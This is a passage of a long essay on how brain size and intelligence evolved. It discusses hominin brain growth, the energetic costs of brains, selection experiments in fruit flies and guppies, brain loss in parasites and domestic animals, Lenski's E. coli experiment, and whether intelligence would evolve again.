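If they are right, brains grow in lineages with a particular way of life, and there is no reason to expect growth in others. But the link with social life is disputed. *Evidence for coevolution of sociality and relative brain size* (2007) reported that the two changed together in 206 species of primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals. Yet spectacled bears live alone and have large brains for their size. When Michaud and colleagues tested 13 possible influences in carnivores, the best model for the whole order included neither group size nor social complexity. It combined the area an individual roams with the species' geographic range, and explained only 12 percent of the variation in relative brain size. According to *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains*, solitary species of African mole-rats tend to have a proportionally larger neocortex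 than those that live in groups, some of which form large colonies. Another difficulty is that Shultz and Dunbar use the social lives of living animals to explain what happened to ancestors whose social lives nobody observed.

Carnivores show how unevenly relative brain size can change within one order. Michaud and colleagues found that it began to evolve faster in dogs and in a group that includes weasels, otters and badgers. They found weaker evidence that its evolution slowed in the branch that includes mongooses and hyenas. Live Science's *New Questions About Purpose of Big Brains* describes an earlier study of carnivores that found decreases in relative brain size as well as increases.

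Average brain size can also rise because small-brained species die out more often, which would support successionists better than a passive spread would. Eric Abelson found evidence of this in carnivores. Over most of the past 40 million years, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive (University of Texas at Austin, *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*). *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in the extinctions that killed many large mammals within roughly the past 100,000 years.

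Those extinctions happened while humans were spreading across the world, so they may not be typical. Even if large-brained species survive longer, they may not become more common if they split into new species less often. Michaud and colleagues checked whether the number of species grew faster among carnivores with larger relative brains, counting both new species and extinctions, and found no effect.

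### Beyond mammals

Mammals make up fewer than a tenth of living vertebrate species. Jerison and colleagues report that birds have brains about as large for their bodies as mammals do, and that reptiles have much smaller ones. A 205-kilogram alligator in their data had a 14-gram brain, a little over half the weight of a cat's. Amphibians and most fish have brains no larger for their bodies than reptiles do. Some electric fish, however, have relative brain sizes in the mammalian range, and sharks and rays overlap with both reptiles and mammals.

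Neuron counts show a similar division. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (Raia and Melchionna, 2026) describes a study of 201 species of mammals, birds, turtles, lizards and snakes. The evolution of neuron numbers rarely sped up, and most of the accelerations happened long ago, for example near the origin of the branch that includes primates, carnivores and hoofed mammals. It slowed down in turtles, lizards and snakes, and species of very different sizes in these groups have similarly low neuron counts. Among the groups compared, neuron numbers rise most steeply with body size in primates.

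Many vertebrates stayed small-brained, which is a problem for the claim that intelligence has risen across life as a whole. The trend toward larger brains in primates began in a branch that already had unusually large brains, and most other branches never had a similar trend. Even among primates, the shared ancestors of marmosets and owl monkeys seem to have lost neocortex.

### Human ancestors

*Hominins* are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Their brains grew from about 450 millilitres in early forms such as *Australopithecus* to about 1,350 in people today. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this growth was gradual or happened in jumps. In 1972, Gould and Niles Eldredge proposed that species generally change in short bursts as they branch off and then stay much the same. They called this theory punctuated equilibrium, and some researchers applied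 it to the human brain.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used the brain volumes of 285 fossil individuals to test whether brains had grown only in bursts when species branched off. If so, the average date of a species should predict brain size, and how much earlier or later than that average an individual lived should not. They found that later individuals within a species tended to have larger brains. Once the model allowed for this and for body mass, neither the average date of a species nor the number of times its ancestors had branched helped predict brain size.

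The result depends partly on where researchers draw the lines between species. Dividing a long, slowly changing lineage into two species turns some of the growth in brain size within it into a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues tried alternative classifications among their 24 versions of the analysis and ran each version 1,000 times with different possible dates, body masses and family trees, and their conclusion held up. But many early species are known from only a handful of skulls, so the evidence is much better for later ones.

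Growth also sped up. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and our own, and fastest in Neanderthals. This gives successionists a real example of the accelerating process that Moravec described. Püschel and colleagues suggest that feedback could explain the acceleration, with larger brains making possible more elaborate social life, technology or language, which in turn favoured still larger brains. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the acceleration depended on conditions that few other lineages have met. The fossil evidence for the acceleration also covers only the last few million years of life's history, which goes back more than three and a half billion years.

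### What does brain size show about intelligence?

Relative brain size predicts some abilities in mammals. In 2016 Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave 140 zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a latched box with food inside. Species with larger brains for their bodies were more likely to open it.

But relative brain size can change without any change in the brain's abilities. The Arabian and draft horses in the table belong to the same species. The draft horse weighs twice as much and has a brain about a third heavier, but its encephalization quotient is 0.85, compared with the Arabian's 1.03. Breeders made draft horses large to pull heavy loads, and the lower quotient doesn't show that this made them less intelligent. The same problem affects the Palaeocene mammals, whose brains grew in absolute size but shrank relative to their bodies.

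Absolute size can mislead too, because some brains have many more neurons per gram than others. The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a brain roughly as heavy as a rhesus monkey's, but the monkey's has about four times as many neurons. Two fossil species with brains of equal volume may have differed just as much in neuron count.

Even a neuron count leaves out how the brain divides up its work. Raia and Melchionna describe a comparison of 51 primate species that focused on Crus I, a part of the cerebellum connected to the front of the cerebral cortex. Its relative size accounted for about half the differences between species in general intelligence and about 80 percent of the differences in self-control. Crus I had expanded separately in some American monkeys and in the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia. This correlation across related species suggests that growth in particular circuits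 may matter more than growth in the whole brain, though it does not show that Crus I causes these abilities.

Some differences between brains leave no mark on the skull. Raccoons feel for food with their front paws, while their relatives the coatis root for it with their snouts. Recordings of brain activity show that the cortex is organized differently in the two animals to suit these habits. Yet Jerison and colleagues found that the folds on the surface of their brains, which an endocast might preserve, look much the same.

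## What does intelligence cost, and when does evolution reduce it?

One reason many lineages never evolved large brains is that brains use a lot of energy. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives the usual figures for humans: the brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass and uses about 20 percent of the body's resting energy. An idle muscle uses little energy, but a brain needs a nearly constant supply, even during sleep. The brain's share is largest in childhood. In 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated that a child's brain uses up to 43 percent of the energy the body needs in a day, and that this peak comes at about the age when the body grows most slowly.

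A larger brain needs more food, so natural selection favours it only if the animal still leaves more surviving offspring. A bird with a slightly larger brain than its neighbours might use up food that would otherwise have gone into eggs, and so lay 5 percent fewer. Where hawks are common, the larger brain might raise each chick's chance of surviving by 10 percent. The bird then leaves 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 times as many surviving offspring as its neighbours, and larger brains spread. Where hawks are rare, the larger brain still helps, but it might raise each chick's chance of surviving by only 2 percent. The bird then leaves 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.969 times as many surviving offspring, and selection favours smaller brains.

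Something similar may happen among small birds in Finland, which pygmy owls hunt more when voles are scarce. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* compares the head sizes of 486 birds over two winters. Birds with larger heads were more likely to escape the owls, but only when the risk of predation was high. The larger-headed birds may have been better fed, so the comparison can't prove that larger brains helped them escape.

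### Why did most vertebrates stay small-brained?

In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) used the cost of brains to explain why some vertebrate classes have much larger brains than others. They proposed that a lineage can evolve a large brain only if parents invest heavily in each of their young and the animals can keep their bodies warm.

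A young animal's growing brain competes with the rest of its body for energy, and a small animal needs to grow quickly because it is easy prey. A parent can ease this competition by giving each offspring more food before it hatches or is born, but it can then produce fewer offspring. This is worthwhile only if the young have a good chance of surviving, for instance because the parent guards or carries its eggs. Song and colleagues compared newborn size with adult brain size in 2,580 species. In birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), species with larger newborns had larger brains for their body size. There was no clear relationship in lampreys, ray-finned fishes, amphibians or reptiles when each class was taken as a whole. The relationship did appear in some fishes, amphibians and reptiles that look after their eggs, but not in cold-blooded species that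 abandon their eggs.

As a cold-blooded animal cools, its brain's energy use falls much less than its whole body's. The brain therefore takes a growing share of the animal's energy, and it also works less well in the cold. In a sample of 1,059 species, Song and colleagues found that brain size rose with both body temperature and newborn size, and that each strengthened the effect of the other. They estimated that the same proportional increase in newborn size goes with an increase in brain size almost three times as large in species one standard deviation warmer than average as in species one standard deviation cooler.

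This helps explain some awkward cases. Coelacanths and hagfishes have small brains despite their remarkably large young, as one would expect if cold bodies limit brain size. Sharks and rays have much larger brains than most other fish, and many of them nourish their young inside the mother's body and stay warmer than the surrounding water. But the temperature data are rough, because Song and colleagues had to use water temperature for all fish. Within individual classes, the link between temperature and brain size was clear only in birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes.

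Warm-bloodedness probably evolved for reasons other than supporting large brains. Song and colleagues suggest that it may have helped the ancestors of birds to fly for long periods and early mammals to stay active at night. If so, the large brains of both groups depended on earlier changes that selection had favoured for other reasons. This weakens the claim that intelligence had to increase, although birds and mammals became warm-blooded independently.

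### Breeding animals to learn

Breeding experiments, unlike comparisons between species, can show that a better brain causes the disadvantages that go with it. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies choose between orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the flies had become markedly better at avoiding the fruit that had tasted bitter.

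In 2003 Mery and Kawecki tested what disadvantage came with this improvement. They made larvae from the selected populations and from unselected ones compete with another strain of fly for limited food. Larvae from the selected populations consistently did worse. The larvae did not have to learn anything about the jellies, so the improved learning ability seemed to harm the flies whether or not they used it.

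*Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies became worse at learning as they evolved to cope with poor food. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies bred for better learning had lives about 15 percent shorter than those of unselected flies. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well when young, though this difference disappeared with age.

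Better learning doesn't always bring such large disadvantages. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers had bred for fast learning. The wasps improved within ten generations, but their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps, and the researchers found only modest disadvantages when they measured traits such as lifespan, fat reserves and egg production. Small changes in wiring might make a brain better at one task, whereas adding tissue is likely to use more energy.

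Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. They could weigh a fish's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed first and then selected offspring according to the parents' brains. They started with three populations of 75 pairs each. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest, and repeated the selection each generation. After two generations, the lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size. In 2013 they reported that large-brained females did better in a test that required them to tell two symbols from four to find food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts than small-brained fish, by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females, and had about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood.

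The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had shown better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) then found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size made no difference to the strategies guppies used when the rewarded choice kept switching. The large-brained fish had about 12 percent more neurons by then, so extra neurons seem to help with some tasks and not others.

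Two later experiments measured survival. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams and, after several weeks, added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies. In *Large brains, short life* (2019), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm kept guppies alone until they died, in tanks with plenty of food and no predators.

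| Measure | Large-brained guppies | Small-brained guppies |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Average lifespan without predators | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |

The difference between the males could easily be due to chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, and the researchers suspect that this made them easier for the predator to see, cancelling any benefit from their brains. Without a predator, large-brained fish had lifespans about 18 percent shorter than small-brained ones.

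These results suggest that guppies should evolve smaller brains where there are fewer predators, but wild guppies haven't. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* reports on guppies that researchers had moved from streams with many predators to streams with few. The results ranged from no clear change in relative brain size in one new population to a 12.5 percent increase in another, so something other than predators must also have mattered. The drawbacks of larger brains may also differ between species. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that smaller guts freed the energy human ancestors needed for larger brains. She was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

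### When brains become smaller or simpler

If a brain's benefits fall while its drawbacks stay the same, selection should reduce it. Kawecki and Brian Hollis showed this with fruit flies, whose males normally compete for mates and have to choose which females to court. The New York Times (2014) reported that when the researchers forced the flies into monogamy, the males became worse at learning within a few dozen generations.

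Evolution seems to have simplified the brains of many worms. In *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida*, Heuer, Müller and colleagues (2010) examined 22 species of annelids, the group that includes earthworms and leeches. They found mushroom bodies, paired brain structures that insects use in learning and smell, only among the errant bristle worms, most of which move about freely and many of which hunt. Earthworms, leeches and tube-dwelling worms had none. The mushroom bodies of worms and insects are so alike that Heuer and colleagues think both groups inherited them from a shared ancestor. If so, the annelids without mushroom bodies must have lost them. But if the structures evolved separately in worms and insects, the simpler worms may never have had any.

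Parasites provide clearer evidence because they can be compared with their free-living relatives. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell note that the head end of a tapeworm usually has about 400 neurons or fewer, a tenth as many as some much smaller free-living flatworms. Dicyemids, which live inside octopuses and their relatives, have no neurons.

Thorny-headed worms, which live in the guts of vertebrates, are close relatives of tiny free-living animals called rotifers. Herlyn, Hembrom and colleagues (2025), in *Substantial Hierarchical Reductions of Genetic and Morphological Traits*, looked for 44 families of microRNAs, short molecules that help control which proteins a cell makes. Free-living rotifers lacked at least 10, a relative that lives on the outside of crustaceans lacked 30, and thorny-headed worms lacked 37. The worms have also lost their digestive tract and about half of a set of genes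 that most animals share. In the few species that anatomists have examined closely, the brain has fewer than 100 cells. Parasitism has evolved more than 200 times in animals, so there have been many opportunities for such losses.

Sponges may have lost a whole nervous system, but this is much less certain. Comb jellies have nerves, while sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat sea animals) do not. If comb jellies were the first group to branch off from all other animals, either nerves evolved twice or sponges and placozoans lost them. Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015), in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems*, warned that errors in reconstructing the family tree may have placed comb jellies too early. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues found evidence that comb jellies did branch off first, but biologists still disagree.

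Brains can also shrink in animals that lead active lives. Kamran Safi and colleagues concluded in 2005 that relative brain size had fallen in bats that fly fast in open spaces and risen in bats that manoeuvre among obstacles. Bats flying in the open may need to process less information, and extra weight may be a greater burden for fast flyers. The team had to estimate ancestral brain size from living bats, so the difference between the two groups is more certain than the direction in which each changed.

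Domestic pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same body size, and domestic cats' brains are about a quarter smaller than wildcats'. People feed these animals and protect them from predators, which reduces the benefit of a large brain. Breeders also prefer calm animals, and smaller brains may be a side effect. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues compared wild American mink, farmed mink and the descendants of mink that had escaped from farms in Poland. Farming had reduced the animals' relative brain size, but the escaped population had regained almost all of the loss within about 50 generations.

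Anthropologists disagree about whether human brains have also shrunk. Skulls from the last ice age tend to have held larger brains than modern skulls do. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and dated the decline to the last 3,000 years or so. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on what others knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the past century, and only 23 came from the period most important to the hypothesis. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why. Human bodies also became smaller after the ice age, which could account for part of any change. If brains did shrink in the last 3,000 years, they did so while people were developing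 modern science, so average brain size is a poor guide to what a society can achieve.

Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell go further and argue that miniaturization and the loss of traits have been at least as common in animal evolution as their opposites. Their many examples are enough to refute the idea that intelligence, once evolved, can only grow. But nobody has counted how often nervous systems became simpler and how often they became more elaborate across the animal kingdom, so the examples cannot show whether losses have outnumbered gains.

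### Does intelligence help a lineage last?

Klotz, who works at a media university in Stuttgart, asks whether general intelligence, the flexible ability to deal with many kinds of problem, helps a species survive over the long term. He thinks people overrate it because they measure success by what humans do well, such as technology. He prefers to measure how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion years. Neither has general intelligence. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have already invented weapons that might wipe them out. Klotz concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative, and that this is a reason for caution about building machines that have it.

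He compares whole groups with a single species. Horseshoe crabs as a group are 450 million years old, but no living species is anywhere near that old. The human lineage also goes back much further than *Homo sapiens*. Mammals have existed for more than 200 million years and vertebrates for more than 500 million. A branch dated from the origin of its newest species will look younger than one dated from the origin of a large group, however useful intelligence may be.

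Humanity's youth is also not a sign of failure. If mammal species last a million years on average and face a constant extinction risk, about 74 percent survive their first 300,000 years, which is roughly the age of our species. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence for either side.

Klotz also chose groups he already knew had lasted a long time. If 1,000 groups each had a 1 percent chance of dying out every million years, about 11 would still exist after 450 million years by luck alone. Almost no lineage has had general intelligence, so the longest-lived ones would probably lack it even if it were very useful. Klotz acknowledges this bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no generally intelligent one has. Only one generally intelligent lineage has existed, or a handful if Neanderthals and other extinct humans count separately.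 The extinction of those other humans would be better evidence for Klotz than the survival of horseshoe crabs, although our own species may have helped cause it.

His argument from mass extinctions has a similar gap. Studies of the catastrophe that killed the large dinosaurs suggest that small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive, and Klotz thinks it significant that brain size is not on the list. But brain size could be missing because researchers didn't test it. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues described the skull of *Ichthyornis*, a close relative of living birds whose lineage died out around that time. *Ichthyornis* lacked the enlarged forebrain of living birds, and they suggested that this difference might help explain which birds survived. One fossil species can't settle whether brains affected survival, but it shows that the question is open.

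Klotz also calls general intelligence perhaps the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Cyanobacteria may be a counterexample. In 2005 Robert Kopp and colleagues proposed that oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed the methane that had been keeping the planet warm, which froze most of its surface. Cyanobacteria survived, but unlike humans, they could not foresee the danger they were creating or try to prevent it.

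The evidence is better on whether larger brains help individual animals. According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, a large brain protects an animal by helping it work out new responses to unfamiliar dangers and shortages. Daniel Sol and colleagues found in 2007 that adult birds die at lower rates in species with larger brains for their body size, a result that Klotz accepts. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) compared 384 species and found that those with relatively larger brains also live longer. *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents* (Møller and Erritzøe, 2017) examined 3,521 dead birds that people had brought to a taxidermist. Those killed by traffic had relatively smaller brains than the others, but not smaller hearts, livers or lungs.

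A lower death rate doesn't show that large-brained species do better overall, because they tend to breed more slowly. In a population of constant size, one new adult replaces each one that dies. A species that loses 10 percent of its adults a year needs only a fifth as many new ones as a species that loses 50 percent, and both populations may be equally secure. Slow breeding can also make it harder to recover from a disaster. Klotz cites a 2016 study by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction because they had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. This is evidence for his distinction between what helps an individual and what helps a species, but it concerns mammals living alongside humans, who can kill slow-breeding animals faster than the animals can reproduce.

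Evidence from primates partly counts against Klotz. *Slowly but Surely* reports that larger-brained primates start breeding later, but more of their young survive to adulthood, which can make up for some or all of the delay. Populations of larger-brained primates and birds also fluctuate less, which should lower their risk of dying out. Among fossil carnivores, large-brained species survived better. Larger brains seem to help some lineages last, at least in some conditions. But none of these animals has general intelligence in Klotz's sense, and none can build a nuclear weapon or deflect an asteroid, so their survival is a poor guide to how long humanity will last.

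## Would intelligence evolve again if life started over?

Larger brains may help some lineages last, but that is far from enough to support the necessity claim, that intelligence like ours had to evolve or very probably would again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything since some moment in the distant past, and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". His reason was *contingency*, the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise. If the asteroid of 66 million years ago had missed the Earth, large dinosaurs might have kept the ecological roles that mammals later took.

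The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris studied the same half-billion-year-old fossils that Gould's book describes but came to nearly the opposite view. His evidence is *convergence*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Sabre-toothed predators, for example, evolved at least three times among the Carnivora and twice more in other groups of mammals. Conway Morris argues that physics and geometry leave only a few good solutions to the problems organisms face, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". He counts something like human intelligence among those destinations, and he subtitled his 2003 book *Life's Solution* *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

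Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that biologists notice the lineages that evolved a convergent trait, such as sabre teeth, but rarely know how many others faced the same conditions and didn't evolve it. Many animals and plants also have no counterpart anywhere, such as elephants, chameleons, the platypus and the octopus. In New Zealand, where bats were the only native land mammals, kiwis, flightless parrots and giant insects evolved instead. Even lineages that take up the same way of life may evolve different traits for it. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and one very long finger.

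### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski began a small version of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could run, using the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He founded 12 populations from a single clone and gave them all the same food, a little glucose. Every day, his team moves a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it doubles six or seven times before the glucose runs out. The team also freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them to let evolution run again from that point.

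The populations have mostly evolved in similar ways. All 12 evolved much faster growth and larger cells than their ancestor, and many of the useful mutations were in the same genes, though seldom at the same place in the DNA. Selection can also erase differences that built up earlier. After 2,000 generations, Lenski's colleagues took a clone from each population and switched it to a different sugar, maltose. At first the clones varied greatly in how well they grew on it, but after 1,000 generations they varied much less.

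The flasks also contain citrate, which many bacteria can eat but *E. coli* normally can't when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began eating it and grew several times larger. By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, none of the other 11 had evolved this ability.

A single very rare mutation could have caused the change, in which case it might have happened in any population at any time. Or the bacteria might have needed other mutations first. Zachary Blount tested this by restarting the population from frozen samples from 16 points in its history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's earlier history had made it more likely.

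Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that using citrate would have given even the original bacteria a slight advantage. But early on, mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much more useful that bacteria with them would have outcompeted any citrate-eaters. Those mutations then changed the cells so that eating citrate became harmful. It became slightly useful again only after further mutations, some of which probably helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product of glucose. By then the competition had eased enough for citrate-eaters to survive and improve.

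Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, thought Lenski's method had caused the long wait. They moved their bacteria to fresh flasks weekly instead of daily, or left them with citrate as their only food. Either way, cells that could eat citrate had days to grow while the rest starved. They obtained 46 independent citrate-eating mutants, some within 12 generations. They also wrote that Lenski's experiments "negate" Gould's theory, because his 12 populations had evolved so similarly apart from citrate use.

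The mutations for eating citrate arose easily, but they were not enough in Lenski's flasks because something else was more useful at the time. Whether evolution repeats itself therefore depends partly on how directly the environment favours the outcome. Intelligence is more like citrate use in Lenski's flasks than in Van Hofwegen and colleagues' weekly flasks, since a slightly better brain has to compete with better armour, faster growth and larger broods. The quick results also depended on a gene that *E. coli* already had, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell but is normally used only without oxygen. When the team started with bacteria that lacked this gene, none evolved to eat citrate.

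### Apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses

The best evidence for the claim that intelligence was bound to evolve is that species on several distant branches of the animal family tree can solve unfamiliar problems. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Some Goffin's cockatoos, which are parrots, will carry two different tools to a box if they need both to get the food out. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts while they search the seabed, a habit that calves learn from their mothers. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves and assemble them into a shelter. Cuttlefish will pass up food they can have now to wait for food they prefer.

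A single behaviour of this kind is weak evidence of general intelligence. For example, hand-reared New Caledonian crows start using sticks as tools without seeing it done, so part of the skill is inborn. The evidence is stronger for apes, crows and parrots, which do well on many different tests, than for cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), which researchers have given fewer tests.

The animals' brains are also very different. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives brain weights of 6 to 15 grams for crows and their relatives, and about 500 grams for both gorillas and oxen. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that large parrots and crows pack their neurons so densely that their forebrains have at least as many as those of some monkeys with much larger brains.

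How much support these cases give depends on what the animals had already inherited, as the philosopher Russell Powell points out in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). If two lineages evolve the same trait because both inherited the same genes and ways of building a body, the repetition shows that the trait was likely given that inheritance, but not that the inheritance itself was likely. Such cases are compatible with Gould's view, because an accident in a distant ancestor may have made all the later repetitions possible, as the citrate gene illustrates on a small scale.

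| Animals compared | When their last shared ancestor lived | What it had already evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and parrots | Roughly 60 million years ago | A warm body and a bird's forebrain |
| Apes and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | A warm body, milk and a neocortex |
| Apes and crows | About 320 million years ago | A backbone and a small, simple forebrain |
| Apes and octopuses | More than 550 million years ago | Nerve cells and perhaps a very simple brain |

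Dolphins therefore add less to the case than octopuses do. They suggest that a very large brain was a likely outcome in at least some branches of placental mammals, whereas octopuses suggest that flexible behaviour can evolve from little more than a worm's nervous system. Blount and colleagues report that, more generally, closely related lineages tend to evolve in similar ways, and outcomes differ more between more distant relatives.

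Even the octopus comparison starts after cells with nuclei, animals and neurons had evolved, and a new origin of life might never produce them. Counting only the groups that evolved intelligence can also make it seem more likely than it is. Of the more than 30 main groups of animals, only the vertebrates, the molluscs and arguably the arthropods, which include honeybees, contain species known for flexible learning.

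### Did birds and mammals build their brains separately?

The comparison between apes and crows depends on how much of the brain their shared ancestor had already evolved. In both birds and mammals, the regions that matter most for complex thought develop from the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain. Much of the pallium becomes the neocortex in mammals, where neurons form layers, and the dorsal ventricular ridge in birds, where they form clusters. Yet signals from the eyes and ears pass through similar circuits in both. Anatomists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits or evolved them separately.

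Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 compared the cells directly. In one, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. Neurons that occupy equivalent places in the adult circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. If the animals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, we would expect their embryos to build them in much the same way.

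Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues used gene activity to identify cell types in the chicken pallium, then compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, matched across the species. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had mostly diverged. The NESS (2025) notes exceptions in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in some cells that resemble those of the mammalian claustrum. Zaremba's team also found that neurons from different parts of the chicken embryo could mature into the same type. Kowatek's *Intelligence on Earth Evolved Independently at Least Twice* quotes Zaremba's conclusion that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types".

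In the third study, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular brain cells. Some of these stretches worked similarly in chickens, mice and humans, which suggests a partly shared genetic toolkit. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* also describes many types of brain cell as deeply conserved across vertebrates whose forebrains have very different layouts.

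Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) calls the studies the best evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved the pathways for intelligence independently. The studies do make it much less likely that the shared ancestor of the two groups had these circuits. But both groups built them partly from inherited cells and genes, so neither started from scratch. The studies also used chickens, which aren't considered as intelligent as crows. They concern the circuits that made high intelligence possible in birds, and don't explain what later led to it in crows and parrots but not in most other birds.

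### Many clever animals, one technological species

Some researchers who search for extraterrestrial life define intelligence as the ability to build a radio telescope, and none of these animals has built one. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that nothing like a human was likely to evolve on another planet, because humans resulted from a long series of particular events that evolution had no tendency to repeat. The biologist Ernst Mayr later made a similar case to the astronomer Carl Sagan, saying that only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has evolved high intelligence. Sagan replied that if there are enough possible paths to intelligence, one of them may well succeed even though each is very unlikely to.

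Sagan's reply is correct on this point. In the fair-coin model too, at least one of many lineages would probably reach a level that any single lineage would probably miss. The success of only one species in 50 billion therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was unlikely for the planet as a whole.

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver treated continents that had long been isolated, such as Australia and South America, as separate experiments in evolution. Each had tens of millions of years, but no species like ours evolved on any of them. He also compared people who see an evolutionary trend toward human-like intelligence to elephants who see one toward long noses.

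His continents did produce clever animals. Australia has cockatoos, and monkeys that reached South America from Africa more than 30 million years ago gave rise to capuchins, some of which crack nuts with stones. The many clever animals suggest that flexible learning is fairly repeatable once animals with complex nervous systems exist. But only one species has developed technology, which seems to need more, including limbs that can handle materials, a way to use fire, and young who learn enough from others for knowledge to build up. Dolphins have no hands and live in water, where they can't use fire. Octopuses can handle materials with their arms, but most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they can't learn from them.

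Humanity's being alone may be only weak evidence that intelligence like ours rarely evolves. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. The first technological species on any planet would also probably find itself alone. If a technological species arose on average every 10 million years once large-brained land animals existed, the chance of a second one in the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared would be about 3 percent.

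The long wait before humans is more informative. At that rate, the chance of 60 million years passing without any technological species would be about 0.25 percent, so the rate was probably lower, at least until brains had grown larger. If such species arose on average every 100 million years, a wait of 60 million years would be unsurprising. It would also be unsurprising if the average were 100 trillion years, but then we would almost certainly not exist.

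### Only a planet with observers has anyone to ask

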